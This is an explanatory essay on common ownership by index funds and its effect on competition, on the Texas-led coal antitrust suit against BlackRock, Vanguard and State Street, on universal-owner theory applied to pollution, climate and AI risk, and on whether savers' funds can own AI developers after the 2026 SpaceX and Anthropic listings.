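A fund manager with stakes in thousands of companies is unlikely to contact an airline about its fare from Dallas to Denver, so critics of the hypothesis ask how a shareholder's interest in rivals' profits could influence the employees who set prices.

In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz suggest how shared ownership of competing companies could keep prices higher without any investor asking for it. Chief executives usually hold shares and options, so they become richer when their company does well. The stronger this link, the more reason they have to do the unpleasant work of cutting costs, which lets the company charge less and take customers from its rivals. An investor who owns only that company wants the link to be strong, but one who owns all the rivals gains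 less from it and can leave it weak simply by approving whatever the board proposes. Costs and prices then stay higher than they would otherwise be.

The data fit the first part of this account. Executives' wealth depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is higher, both across many companies and in a study of companies before and after their common ownership changed. This is consistent with the Big Three's approval of nearly all pay packages, although the funds' low fees could also explain those votes. Either way, the funds' customers own companies whose executives feel less pressure to compete.

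### The coal case

In November 2024 eleven states with Republican attorneys general, led by Texas, sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They accused the three managers of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce the coal supply. Two more states had joined by January 2025. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the three together owned between 25 and 34 per cent of seven listed coal producers, and smaller stakes in two others. The states pointed out that the managers had joined climate groups whose aims implied less coal, voted against directors over climate disclosure and held talks with the coal companies.

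| Change from 2019 to 2022, as the states allege | Output, per cent | Price, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Listed producers of coal for power stations | −19.2 | +25.5 |
| Listed producers in the southern Powder River Basin | −18.2 | +21.2 |
| Privately held producers in the same basin | +6.1 | +21.2 |

Comparison with the private companies makes the allegation more persuasive, because they sold the same coal at the same prices but did not have these shareholders. The managers reply that the pandemic had already cut output in 2020 and that output then rose until 2022. Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reports that they also deny telling any producer to cut output or coordinating their investments. BlackRock told the court that coal production had fallen because power stations had been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken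 Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

The law at issue is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids buying or using shares in ways that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them to reduce competition. On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle ruled that the exemption would not protect the managers if they had used their votes and meetings as the states alleged. He let the federal and state antitrust claims proceed and dismissed three other counts. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the managers did anything wrong.

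The federal government had supported the states in May 2025, in its first formal statement to a federal court on the subject. The Justice Department, joined by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that the law protects most index investing and ordinary efforts to improve corporate governance, but not investors who use shares in competing companies to encourage an industry to produce less. The FTC added that a social purpose is no defence. Both agencies tied their position to President Trump's policy of producing more coal, which suggests that they might be less eager to pursue a similar case in another industry. The idea that shared minority stakes could weaken competition was already in the government's 2023 merger guidelines, but Mondaq's *The Texas v BlackRock ESG Case* describes the statement as apparently the agencies' first use of it in active litigation.

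Vanguard settled on 25 February 2026, agreeing to pay 29.5 million dollars and denying wrongdoing. The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) bars it for five years from advising American companies to cut emissions, nominating directors, submitting shareholder proposals or threatening to sell shares to get its way. It must begin each meeting with a company by stating that its funds do not intend to influence strategy or operations. Vanguard also promised to try, by the end of June 2027, to offer a choice of voting policy to investors in funds that hold at least half of its American share assets, and to keep offering a choice until at least June 2032.

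BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, and in March 2026 they asked the judge to reject claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that too many other markets lie between their shareholdings and a household's bill. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for such indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). The two managers filed their last arguments on the point in May. Democrat Nathan Johnson won the Texas attorney general election in November, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, so the office leading the suit is about to change party.

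Even a complete victory for the states would not test the common-ownership hypothesis, because the states accuse the fund managers of an active campaign and the hypothesis predicts harm from shared ownership alone. If Antón and his colleagues are right, a fund that never pressures any company, and so falls well within the exemption, could still weaken competition by leaving executives without strong incentives.

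The settlement also leaves unclear what a fund should aim for. Vanguard must seek "the best long-term investment returns for investors in each fund". For a fund that owns every coal producer, those returns might be highest if all of them produced less. A later clause allows Vanguard to promote shareholder value "at the particular company in question", which would rule out favouring that company's rivals.

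### A family as owner, customer and worker

When companies compete less, a saver gains as an owner but pays more as a customer. Suppose weak competition raises all consumer prices in the United States by 1 per cent. Assume that Americans spend 22 trillion dollars a year, that companies' extra revenue of 220 billion dollars is all profit, and that their shares are worth 123.7 trillion, as in mid-2026. Assume also that each family buys a typical mix of goods and owns a typical mix of shares. A family bears part of the cost in proportion to its spending and receives part of the profit in proportion to its shares. It breaks even when

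*shares owned = annual spending × (value of all shares / total consumer spending)*

The ratio in brackets is 123.7 / 22, or about 5.6. To break even, a family therefore needs about $5.60 in shares for every dollar it spends in a year. The size of the price rise doesn't affect this, because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

The small holding in the table below is typical of shareholding families in the poorer half. The other two holdings are rough averages from the ownership figures given earlier, and the spending figures are assumptions.

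| Family | Shares owned | Yearly spending | Extra cost | Extra profit | Shares needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small holding | $12,600 | $45,000 | $450 | $22 | $253,000 |
| Average between the median and the top tenth | $230,000 | $80,000 | $800 | $409 | $450,000 |
| Average in the top tenth | $4.5 million | $200,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1.1 million |

The family with a small holding gets back 5 cents of every extra dollar it pays in higher prices. The average family in the top tenth gets back 4 dollars for every extra dollar, but a few very large fortunes raise that average. A family with 1 million dollars in shares and the same spending would lose slightly. A retired teacher with a promised pension pays the higher prices and receives none of the profit directly.

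The calculation overstates the owners' gain, because companies that charge more also sell less. In the example of companies A and B, customers paid at least 130 dollars more because A did not cut its price, but the two companies together were only 70 dollars better off. They lost the other 60 dollars in profit on 20 sales that never took place. If owners generally keep 70 of every 130 dollars, the break-even holdings rise to about 470,000 dollars for the first family and 2.1 million for the third.

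Families may also lose as workers. Companies that sell less need fewer employees, and an owner of two rivals gains little when one raises wages to hire the other's staff. The airline and cereal studies did not test for these effects. If wages fell by 1 per cent, a worker who earns 50,000 dollars would lose 500 dollars a year. If that worker owned shares worth 12,600 dollars, they would return about 13 dollars of that, assuming total American wages of 13 trillion dollars.

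So a manager that votes only to raise the value of its funds could act against the interests of most families invested in them. Letting savers vote might not help, because the families above the break-even point own most of the shares. The income link works in this case, but the people who receive the profit also pay part of it.

Families with small holdings also benefit from the cheap, diversified funds that contribute to common ownership. An index fund that charges 0.05 per cent saves the first family about 120 dollars a year compared with a fund that charges 1 per cent. A price rise of 1 per cent costs the family 428 dollars after counting its share of the extra profit, so the saving would cover a rise of up to about 0.3 per cent. The evidence is too divided to show whether common ownership has raised prices across the economy by more than that, or at all.

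## When owning the whole market gives a reason to curb harm

A fund that owns shares across the whole market has some reason to prefer higher air fares, because it owns shares in all the airlines. It also has some reason to prefer less pollution, because it owns shares in the companies that pollution damages. A *universal owner* is an investor so widely diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. According to universal-owner theory, it should press a company to give up profit whenever earning that profit costs the investor's other holdings more. If this worked, savers would have some protection from harmful companies even though hardly anyone asks them what they want.

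### What a universal owner counts

Suppose an index fund owns 8 per cent of every listed company, and one of those companies can gain 100 million dollars by dumping waste in a river. The dumping would cost other listed companies 150 million dollars, because breweries and hotels downstream would have to treat their water. It would also cause 500 million dollars of harm outside the fund's portfolio, through illness, lost fishing and damage to small businesses. The polluting company's founder owns 20 per cent of it and nothing else.

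| Million dollars | Everyone | Fund with 8% of every company | Founder with 20% of the polluter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter's gain | +100 | +8 | +20 |
| Harm to other listed companies | −150 | −12 | 0 |
| Harm to people outside the portfolio | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −550 | −4 | +20 |

The fund objects because it would lose 4 million dollars, while the founder wants to go ahead because the founder would gain 20 million. The 500 million dollars of harm to outsiders affects neither decision.

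The fund has a reason to object whenever the harm to other listed companies exceeds the polluter's gain. This is true whether it owns 1 per cent of every company or 8, because it bears the same percentage of the harm as it receives of the gain. In the profit-weight formula, the fund wants the polluter to give other listed companies' profits a weight of 1. If the waste cost those companies only 90 million dollars, the fund would gain 0.8 million and have no reason to object, even though society would still lose 490 million.

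The size of the fund's stake does affect how much it can justify spending to stop the pollution. Its savers would gain as long as this cost them less than 4 million dollars. But its manager would collect only a tiny fraction of that amount in fees, as with other stewardship.

### From Hawley and Williams to Condon and Gordon

Urwin (2011) writes in *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* that Robert Monks and Nell Minow introduced the term "universal owner" in 1996. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the theory a few years later, arguing that an investor with a representative sample of the economy loses money from any inefficiency in it, and so should try to improve economic conditions instead of accepting them. Urwin found few funds that promoted the idea. His examples were Norway's state fund, CalPERS, and funds in Canada, France, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Other funds worked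 to short-term targets or found the financial case hard to demonstrate.

Urwin also reports an estimate that the 3,000 largest listed companies caused 2.15 trillion dollars of environmental damage in 2008, equal to almost 7 per cent of their revenue. That figure includes harm to everyone, so it does not show how much falls on shareholders. In the river example, shareholders would bear 150 million of the 650 million dollars of harm.

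The law professor Madison Condon applies the theory to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) to explain why large diversified investors were pressing oil companies to cut production. She imagines BlackRock forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 per cent, which lowers their share prices by 20 per cent, costing BlackRock 6.3 billion dollars. Using a standard economic model of the climate, she estimates that the cut would save the rest of BlackRock's portfolio 9.7 billion dollars of damage over a century, discounted at 7 per cent a year, for a net gain of 3.4 billion dollars.

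Condon values the holdings in Exxon and Chevron at 31.5 billion dollars, so the portfolio would gain from the cut unless the share prices fell by more than about 31 per cent. The result is more sensitive to what other oil producers do. If they replaced just over a third of the oil that the two companies stopped selling, the climate benefit would fall below 6.3 billion dollars and the portfolio would lose money. Condon calls the example an oversimplification and says that coordinated action across the industry would work better than pressure on one or two firms.

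Her evidence that investors think this way is indirect. Index funds have been among the most vocal in demanding that oil companies disclose climate risks, although they cannot sell the shares if they dislike what they learn. Shareholders with concentrated stakes support climate resolutions less than diversified institutions do. Both facts fit the theory, but the legal scholar Dorothy Lund offers another explanation: the Big Three adopted climate policies to please their clients. That would also explain why the managers retreated when the politics changed, even though the climate damage to their portfolios remained.

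Condon does not think the incentive leads to the socially best level of emissions. If all oil companies cut production together, the price of oil rises, and they recover some of their losses from customers. A carbon tax would also raise the price, but the government would keep the revenue. Universal owners may therefore prefer to organise a cut themselves to prevent a tax. The states in the coal case accuse the Big Three of something similar. Condon also questions whether unelected financial firms should make such decisions.

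Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, makes a narrower case in *Systematic Stewardship*. Owning 500 companies protects an investor against a fire at one factory, but not against a recession or a financial crisis, which hits them all at once. Gordon argues that diversified funds should use their influence to reduce these market-wide risks, because lower risk for the same return makes savers better off. Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, quotes him as seeing "no trade-off of investor welfare for social welfare" in this approach. Gordon does not expect it to remove all the harm companies do, pointing out that savers have interests outside their portfolios, many people own few shares, and much of the economy is privately held.

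### Why the incentive is weaker than it looks

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) tests the theory against data on what index funds own. *Portfolio primacy* is the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's term for putting the value of the whole portfolio ahead of the value of any one company in it. He finds that index funds can influence few of the big polluters, would bear little of the financial cost of the damage, and have conflicting interests among themselves.

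Index funds mainly buy listed companies, which account for only 30 per cent of the emissions of 224 large fossil fuel producers. Many listed companies also have a dominant shareholder. Sometimes this is a government, which an index fund has little hope of persuading to sell less of its own oil. Tallarita examined the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94 per cent of their market value is in companies where insiders, including governments, own more than a fifth of the shares.

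The funds also own little in the countries that climate change will hurt most. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its output, but provide only 8 per cent of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Tallarita estimates that these funds bear less than half of the climate damage that a fund spread evenly across the world economy would. The funds also benefit only from measures that protect companies. For example, a company can preserve its profits by moving its offices away from a flooding coast, but this does not protect the people who live there.

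Investors also give little weight to the distant future. Suppose a measure would prevent 1 trillion dollars of damage in 2100, and a fund owns 1 per cent of the world economy. The most the fund should pay for the measure in 2023, 77 years earlier, is

*0.01 × 1 trillion / (1 + r)^77*

where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the fund marks down future money. Most experts consider a rate of 1 to 3 per cent right for public decisions about the climate. At 2 per cent, the fund should pay up to 2.2 billion dollars. Stock market investors typically want returns of 7 per cent or more, and at 7 per cent the fund should pay no more than 55 million, about one-fortieth as much. Tallarita concedes that nobody knows exactly how markets discount climate damage, but thinks the higher rate more realistic.

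His last objection is that one manager runs many funds whose interests can conflict. He simulates an emissions cut that lowers the value of oil companies by 1 trillion dollars and raises the value of all other companies by 1.2 trillion, so an owner of the whole market would gain. State Street's S&P 500 fund gains 2.6 billion dollars, but its energy fund, which is about one-sixteenth the size, loses 4.2 billion. The energy fund's loss is larger because the damage falls on a few oil companies, while the benefit is spread over thousands of others. Overall, the State Street funds in the simulation lose money. The law requires a manager to serve the investors in each fund, so the manager may not sacrifice one fund's investors to help another's.

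Condon answers this last point well by noting that a pension fund pays all its members from a single pool, so it has no energy investors to protect. Gosling likewise treats pension funds and other asset owners as the real universal owners, because managers only carry out the owners' instructions. But this leaves the job of curbing harm to funds that have far fewer votes than the Big Three.

The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock identified another obstacle, which applies to pension funds as well. Directors owe their duties to their own company, so the polluter's directors cannot justify giving up 100 million dollars by saying it would help their shareholders' other investments. Condon replies that courts rarely second-guess directors who can give any rational business reason for a decision. That helps when a company discloses its emissions or sets a target, but a business reason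 for giving up a fifth of the company's value is harder to find.

The columnist Matt Levine raised a more practical objection to Tallarita. He wrote that even if regulation would be better, "BlackRock will probably do something anyway" when politicians do nothing. Tallarita agrees that governments have done too little, but worries that voters who expect index funds to deal with the problem will be less willing to accept a costly climate law. Levine's objection is weaker now that BlackRock has largely left Climate Action 100+ and Vanguard has agreed that for five years it will not advise American companies to cut emissions.

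### Gosling's two-part test

Gosling, a finance scholar, proposes two tests for when universal-owner theory justifies a pension fund acting without asking its members. There must be credible evidence that reducing a harm would improve the portfolio's returns for the risk it takes, and evidence that investors can reduce the harm without exposing savers to excessive costs. He applies both tests to limiting global warming to 1.5°C, a goal many investors adopted.

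The estimates he collects show how the financial case changes with the level of warming.

| Scenarios compared | Estimated value of a diversified share portfolio in the first scenario |
|---|---|
| Orderly path to 2°C instead of 4°C | over 60% higher |
| 2°C instead of 3.3°C | 27% higher |
| 2°C instead of 2.5°C | about 4% higher |
| Net zero emissions by 2050 instead of countries' current pledges | 10 to 13% lower after ten years |

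The last row comes from the asset manager Allianz, and the others from independent researchers and actuaries. Critics consider studies like Allianz's complacent because they count the early cost of cutting emissions but omit much of the later damage. Gosling agrees with the critics about high levels of warming. He concludes that a diversified investor would gain if governments limited warming to 2°C instead of the roughly 3°C that current policies imply, but that the financial benefit of limiting it to 1.5°C is uncertain.

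The best financial argument for the stricter goal is that warming above 1.5°C could set off irreversible changes. Many of these would unfold too slowly to matter to a pension fund. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea levels by about 7 metres, but probably over at least 1,000 years. A collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe could do serious economic damage much sooner, though scientists are very uncertain about when it might happen.

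A fund that aims for 1.5°C also risks savers' money if the world misses the target, because investments that pay off only if governments act quickly could do badly. In a poll by the journal *Nature*, fewer than 5 per cent of the climate scientists who responded expected warming to stay below that level.

Gosling's second test is harder to pass. Investors' pressure must noticeably affect a company, its managers must respond by polluting less, and competitors must not offset the reduction. He concludes that investors can influence companies to some extent, but nowhere near enough to determine how much the world warms. He recommends more modest aims, such as pressing companies to stop lobbying against climate policies they publicly support.

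### Whether investor pressure lowered emissions

Investors who talk to companies often report success. In one study that Gosling reviews, companies did what the investor asked in 13 per cent of cases on environmental and social subjects and 10 per cent of cases on climate change. When several investors acted together, the rate approached 50 per cent. But many of the requests were for disclosure or a new policy, which cost the company little.

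José Azar, one of the economists behind the airline study, and his colleagues found that companies in which the Big Three owned more shares emitted less. A stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between companies, went with emissions about 2 per cent lower. To test whether the managers were simply buying cleaner companies, the researchers studied companies that had moved between two stock indices, which changes how many of their shares index funds must buy. The results supported a causal effect, but the researchers did not regard them as proof. Gosling notes that even if the effect is real, it happens once rather than every year. Some companies may also have sold polluting plants to new owners who kept them running.

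A field experiment gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, worked with a stock index provider. The provider sent letters to 300 companies chosen at random from 1,227, encouraging them to commit to a science-based climate target if they wanted to remain in its climate indices. After a year, 21.0 per cent of the companies that received a letter had committed, compared with 15.7 per cent of the others, a difference of about 16 companies in 300.

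Heeb and Kölbel (2025) explained at a conference presentation of *The Impact of Climate Engagement* that the threat behind the letters was the provider's rule giving companies without a verified target less weight in the index. Exchange-traded funds tracking the indices held only about $100 million, but the institutions that licensed the indices managed more than $1 trillion. Heeb and Kölbel conclude that investors can change corporate policy when they combine a feasible request with a credible threat to leave. An ordinary index fund can make such a request, but it can't credibly threaten to leave because it has to keep the shares.

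The experiment measured promises to set targets, which do not by themselves cut emissions. It also left out companies that Climate Action 100+ was already pressing, including the largest polluters. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2024), in *Engagement Experiment*, registered a second trial, in which a small shareholder asks 28 of 56 large companies to set up a board committee on environmental and social issues. If the letters had the same effect as in the first experiment, only one or two of the 28 companies would change their behaviour, too few to distinguish from chance.

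Hastreiter (2024), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, studied the companies missing from the first experiment. Climate Action 100+, the world's largest investor coalition on climate change, had begun pressing these companies, and he compared how they changed afterward with how similar companies changed over the same period. He found no evidence that the coalition had reduced emissions or improved disclosure, although the companies did set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, which they may still meet.

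If Hastreiter is right, the departure of BlackRock and State Street in early 2024 probably made little immediate difference to emissions, but it may have made companies less willing to set new targets or keep old ones.

Norway's fund has been careful about claiming credit. FCLTGlobal's *Climate Action at NBIM* reports that the fund withdrew two of its first four shareholder resolutions after the companies made commitments. But the fund, a minority investor, acknowledged that regulators, other shareholders and market forces were pressing the same companies. Its motives are also mixed. Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) describes the fund's goal as the highest financial return within a Ministry of Finance mandate that also includes a long-term aim of net zero emissions. Norwegian voters, through their government, therefore supply part of the reason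 for the fund's climate work.

Lenders may have more influence than shareholders because a company that needs a loan cannot ignore a refusal. Gosling cites a study in which power companies whose banks had strict coal policies closed coal-fired plants 41 per cent faster than others. He estimates that the policies raised the yearly closure rate from about 3 to 4.5 per cent. A fund that buys existing shares from other investors gives the company no new money, so it cannot pressure the company by refusing a loan.

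Many of the successful requests in these studies also raised the company's share price or reduced its risk. Investors who owned only that company would have welcomed them too, so they are weak evidence for universal-owner theory. The theory's distinctive prediction is that diversified investors will make a company give up profit to benefit their other holdings. Gosling expects such requests to succeed much less often, and he reviews no evidence to the contrary.

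### AI as a risk to the whole portfolio

Hawley and Jon Lukomnik, a pension investment specialist, list AI alongside climate change and drug-resistant infections as a risk that diversified investors should try to reduce. If AI caused a catastrophe that damaged most companies, a universal owner would lose far more than it could gain from one company cutting corners on safety.

For example, suppose a fund has 1 trillion dollars in shares, and a safety measure lowers the chance of a disaster that would halve their value from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. On average, the measure saves the fund 0.001 × 500 billion dollars, or 500 million. If the fund owns 5 per cent of the companies developing AI, those companies could together spend up to 10 billion dollars on the measure before the fund's share of the cost exceeded that saving. A founder with a large stake in one of them and few other investments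 would want that company to spend much less.

One of Tallarita's objections, that investors discount distant losses, is weaker for a near-term AI disaster. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a dollar lost in 2100 is worth less than 1 cent today, but a dollar lost in ten years is worth 51 cents. Investors who ignore most climate damage would still have to take such a disaster seriously.

Showing that AI passes Gosling's first test is much harder, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probabilities. If the measure in the example lowered the risk by only one-hundredth of a percentage point, the companies could justify spending $1 billion instead of $10 billion. Universal owners also profit from AI, because the same fund holds the companies that sell it and thousands that hope to cut costs with it. A delay that reduces the risk may therefore also postpone a large gain. Showing investors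 how powerful AI could become might even encourage them to finance faster development.

In the second test, as with oil production, if shareholders persuade one company to slow down, a rival with different owners may take its place. This gives funds a reason to support rules that bind all developers. The shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta mostly asked for reports, and none passed.

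Norway's fund published its expectations on AI in 2023. It asked boards to take responsibility for their companies' use of AI, explain how their systems work and manage the risks, and it supported comprehensive regulation. A well-run company might do most of this in its own interest. The fund did not ask any company to give up profit to protect the rest of the portfolio, which universal-owner theory would sometimes require.

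### Harm that raises total profits

A universal owner has no financial reason to object when companies harm workers or other people in ways that increase total profits. Suppose a company replaces staff with AI systems and saves 100 million dollars a year in wages after paying for the systems. The former employees spend 80 million dollars less a year, and other listed companies lose 20 million in profit, because they lose the sales but also avoid the cost of making the goods. A fund that owns 8 per cent of every company gains 8 million dollars from the wage savings and loses 1.6 million from the lower sales, so it is 6.4 million better off.

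The result would be similar if every company did the same, because both the savings and the lost sales would grow. The fund would object only if other companies lost more than 100 million dollars in profit for every 100 million saved in wages. Lost sales alone could hardly cause that, since the workers had only 100 million to spend. Some advocates include inequality among the risks that universal owners should reduce. To show that inequality hurts shareholders, they would need to argue that it leads to unrest, a deep recession or higher taxes on profits.

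Some of the people who lose their jobs may be members of the fund. The fund's returns include their gains on shares but not their lost wages.

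## Whether savers' funds can own the companies that AI creates

An index fund that owns every listed company does not own private companies or those that don't exist yet. If AI makes new companies rich while established ones stagnate, savers could keep every share they have today and end up owning a small part of the economy. The income link would weaken even if companies kept paying dividends.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

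The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a warning from the Industrial Revolution. Before it, most capital was land, and a small class of aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had become a minor force, in many countries without a political revolution. This happened even though the new industries needed huge investments in canals, railways and factories, which seemed to favor people who already had capital.

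Millidge attributes this to a change in the form of capital. A field yields about the same every year, but the profits from a successful factory could pay for a second one and then a third. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never had to sell much of the business to landowners. He expects AI to create new forms of capital, such as computing power and AI systems, and thinks the owners of today's capital may be slow to invest in them.

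Index funds may not solve this problem, even though they buy into new industries automatically. Millidge argues that the funds ordinary people use hold mostly large, established companies, and that no fund can buy a share of every start-up. A pension fund can invest in young companies through a venture capital fund, but every firm in that chain takes a fee, and the saver has no say.

Some of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that the objectors were counting only the families that kept their fortunes, whereas nobles made up roughly 2 per cent of Europe's population in the 18th century. Even if most heirs had stayed rich, they would have lost their power over the economy. This would resemble the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live well but no longer decide much.

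The comparison with aristocrats understates how easily index funds can move their money. A fund can sell shares in an old company and buy shares in a new one the same day. Many aristocrats could not legally sell their estates, because entails and family settlements reserved the land for the next heir.

### How much newcomers take from an index investor

Suppose savers own all listed companies, which are worth 100 trillion dollars. New private companies grow until they are worth 50 trillion, and then they list. The savers' index fund sells some of its old shares to buy the new ones at the market price. The savers still have 100 trillion dollars, but the market is now worth 150 trillion, so their share of it has fallen from 100 per cent to 67. If this happens *n* times,

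*savers' share = (1 − f)^n*

where *f* is the newcomers' fraction of the market when they join. With *f* at one-third, savers would own 30 per cent of the market after three rounds. Between rounds they keep pace with it, because the fund holds everything. New savings would slow the decline.

In 2026 the newcomers' fraction is much smaller than one-third. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, was worth about 1.77 trillion dollars when it listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth 1.5 trillion in November, and OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion. These valuations total 4.5 trillion dollars, or 3.7 per cent of the American stock market's mid-year value. If these three companies were the only newcomers, savers would keep 96 per cent of their former share.

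Companies that listed long before the AI boom have produced gains on the same scale. The chip maker Nvidia alone gained over 4 trillion dollars in value between the end of 2022 and late 2025, and index funds held its shares throughout. So far, Millidge's argument describes a risk to savers more than their actual experience. It would become more accurate if AI-run start-ups began taking customers from established companies across many industries at once.

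### Why young companies stay private

Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect more of the growth to happen before companies go public. They call this trend the "privatization of returns". They calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology and know-how, which outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can send experts to examine a start-up's software, but a small investor can't and so will pay less for the same share. The start-up doesn't want to publish the details because rivals would read them. They add that inequality could strengthen the trend. Companies accept the drawbacks of listing because it gives them access to many more people's savings. If a few people owned nearly everything, the rest of the population's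 savings would be too small to justify those drawbacks.

The 19 per cent figure is a rough guide. It divides the estimated value of private companies' shares by the assets of all non-financial corporations, so it would rise if investors valued private companies more highly, even if no more companies stayed private. It also includes old family businesses that were never going to list.

The economists Ararat Gocmen, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Vrinda Mittal provide more direct evidence that private markets favour the rich. American securities rules largely restrict investment in private companies to institutions and wealthy individuals. The economists found that rich Americans supplied 2 per cent of the money that early-stage American companies raised in 2004 and 6 per cent in 2022. By the end of 2022 these investments were worth 327 billion dollars, almost double what the same money would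 have been worth in any major American share index.

The economists tested whether this money changed companies' behaviour by studying an expansion of a federal tax break for investors in small companies. Where the tax break drew in more rich investors, start-ups stayed private for longer and income inequality rose. The economists also simulated rich investors buying the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, instead of start-ups. In that simulation, the share of wealth belonging to the richest 0.5 per cent of Americans would have grown 26 per cent less between 2010 and 2022.

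Opening these markets to everyone might not spread the gains evenly. The same investors tended to do well year after year, which suggests that returns depend on skill and connections as well as permission to invest. The best start-ups can choose their investors, so a retirement fund that entered late might be left with deals that others had turned down.

AI developers also differ from Millidge's industrialists in a way that helps savers. A mill owner could grow by reinvesting profits, but training AI systems has cost more than the developers earn, so they have had to sell large stakes to investors. Private investors will supply only so much money. In September OpenAI sought 30 billion dollars at a valuation of at least 1.4 trillion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company lowered both targets because investors showed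 less interest than it had hoped. Developers that need this much money have a strong reason to list on a stock exchange. A start-up that used cheap AI systems to do the work of a thousand employees would need much less, and could stay private for as long as its founders liked.

### The listings of 2026

Two leading AI developers reached the stock market in 2026, each through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. One was SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year (Michigan Public, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). *Thrust and Drag*, by Pathmanathan, Maglioli and colleagues, reports that SpaceX sold only 4.86 per cent of its shares and raised 86.25 billion dollars.

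Anthropic broke that record on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) says that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at 83 dollars each, for 93.5 billion dollars. That is about 6 per cent of the 1.5 trillion dollar valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another 26 billion dollars of shares at the same price.

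| AI developer | Position in early December 2026 | Share of company sold to the public in its 2026 IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed since 2004 | None |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | None |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed in June 2026 | 4.9% |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | About 6% |
| OpenAI | Private | None |

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). By December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

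SpaceX and Anthropic both set shares aside for private individuals in their IPOs. SpaceX allocated about 20 per cent of its offering to them, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026) reports that every eligible customer who asked for shares at five large American brokers received some. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20 per cent. Because Anthropic sold only 6 per cent of the company, private individuals could have bought a claim to at most 1.2 per cent of its future profits at the offer price.

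### When index funds can buy

Most savers who use index funds will own these companies only once the index adds them. Index providers usually make a new company wait, so that its price can settle, and require a minimum *free float*, the part of a company's shares that investors can trade. Those rules suited small companies that sold much of their stock, but they would have kept some of the largest companies in America out of the indices. Several providers therefore changed the rules in 2026.

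Since May, a company newly listed on the Nasdaq exchange can join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days if its size would place it among the index's 40 largest companies. Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10 per cent of a company's shares trade freely, and now counts a company at no more than three times the value of its free float. Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a company worth 1 trillion dollars that floats 6 per cent of its shares, worth 60 billion. Nasdaq would count the company at 180 billion, or about 1 per cent of the index. If funds with 600 billion dollars track the index, they must buy 6 billion dollars of the shares, which is 10 per cent of the float but only 0.6 per cent of the company.

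Anthropic's case is very close to this example. It will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that funds with over 800 billion dollars track the index. If these funds buy the expected 6 billion dollars of Anthropic shares, a saver in one of them would hold about 75 cents' worth for every 100 dollars invested. The bank JPMorgan expects twice as much buying. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that total buying, including by funds that follow other indices, could exceed 19 billion dollars in the first month. Nineteen billion dollars is only 1.3 per cent of the company.

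S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compiles the S&P 500, considered similar changes and rejected them. A company must still have traded for 12 months, float at least 10 per cent of its shares and have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) says it did not want to waive these tests for a company just because it is large. It did relax the float rule for its total-market indices, which aim to hold nearly the whole market, so a company with a small float can now join them if that float is valuable enough.

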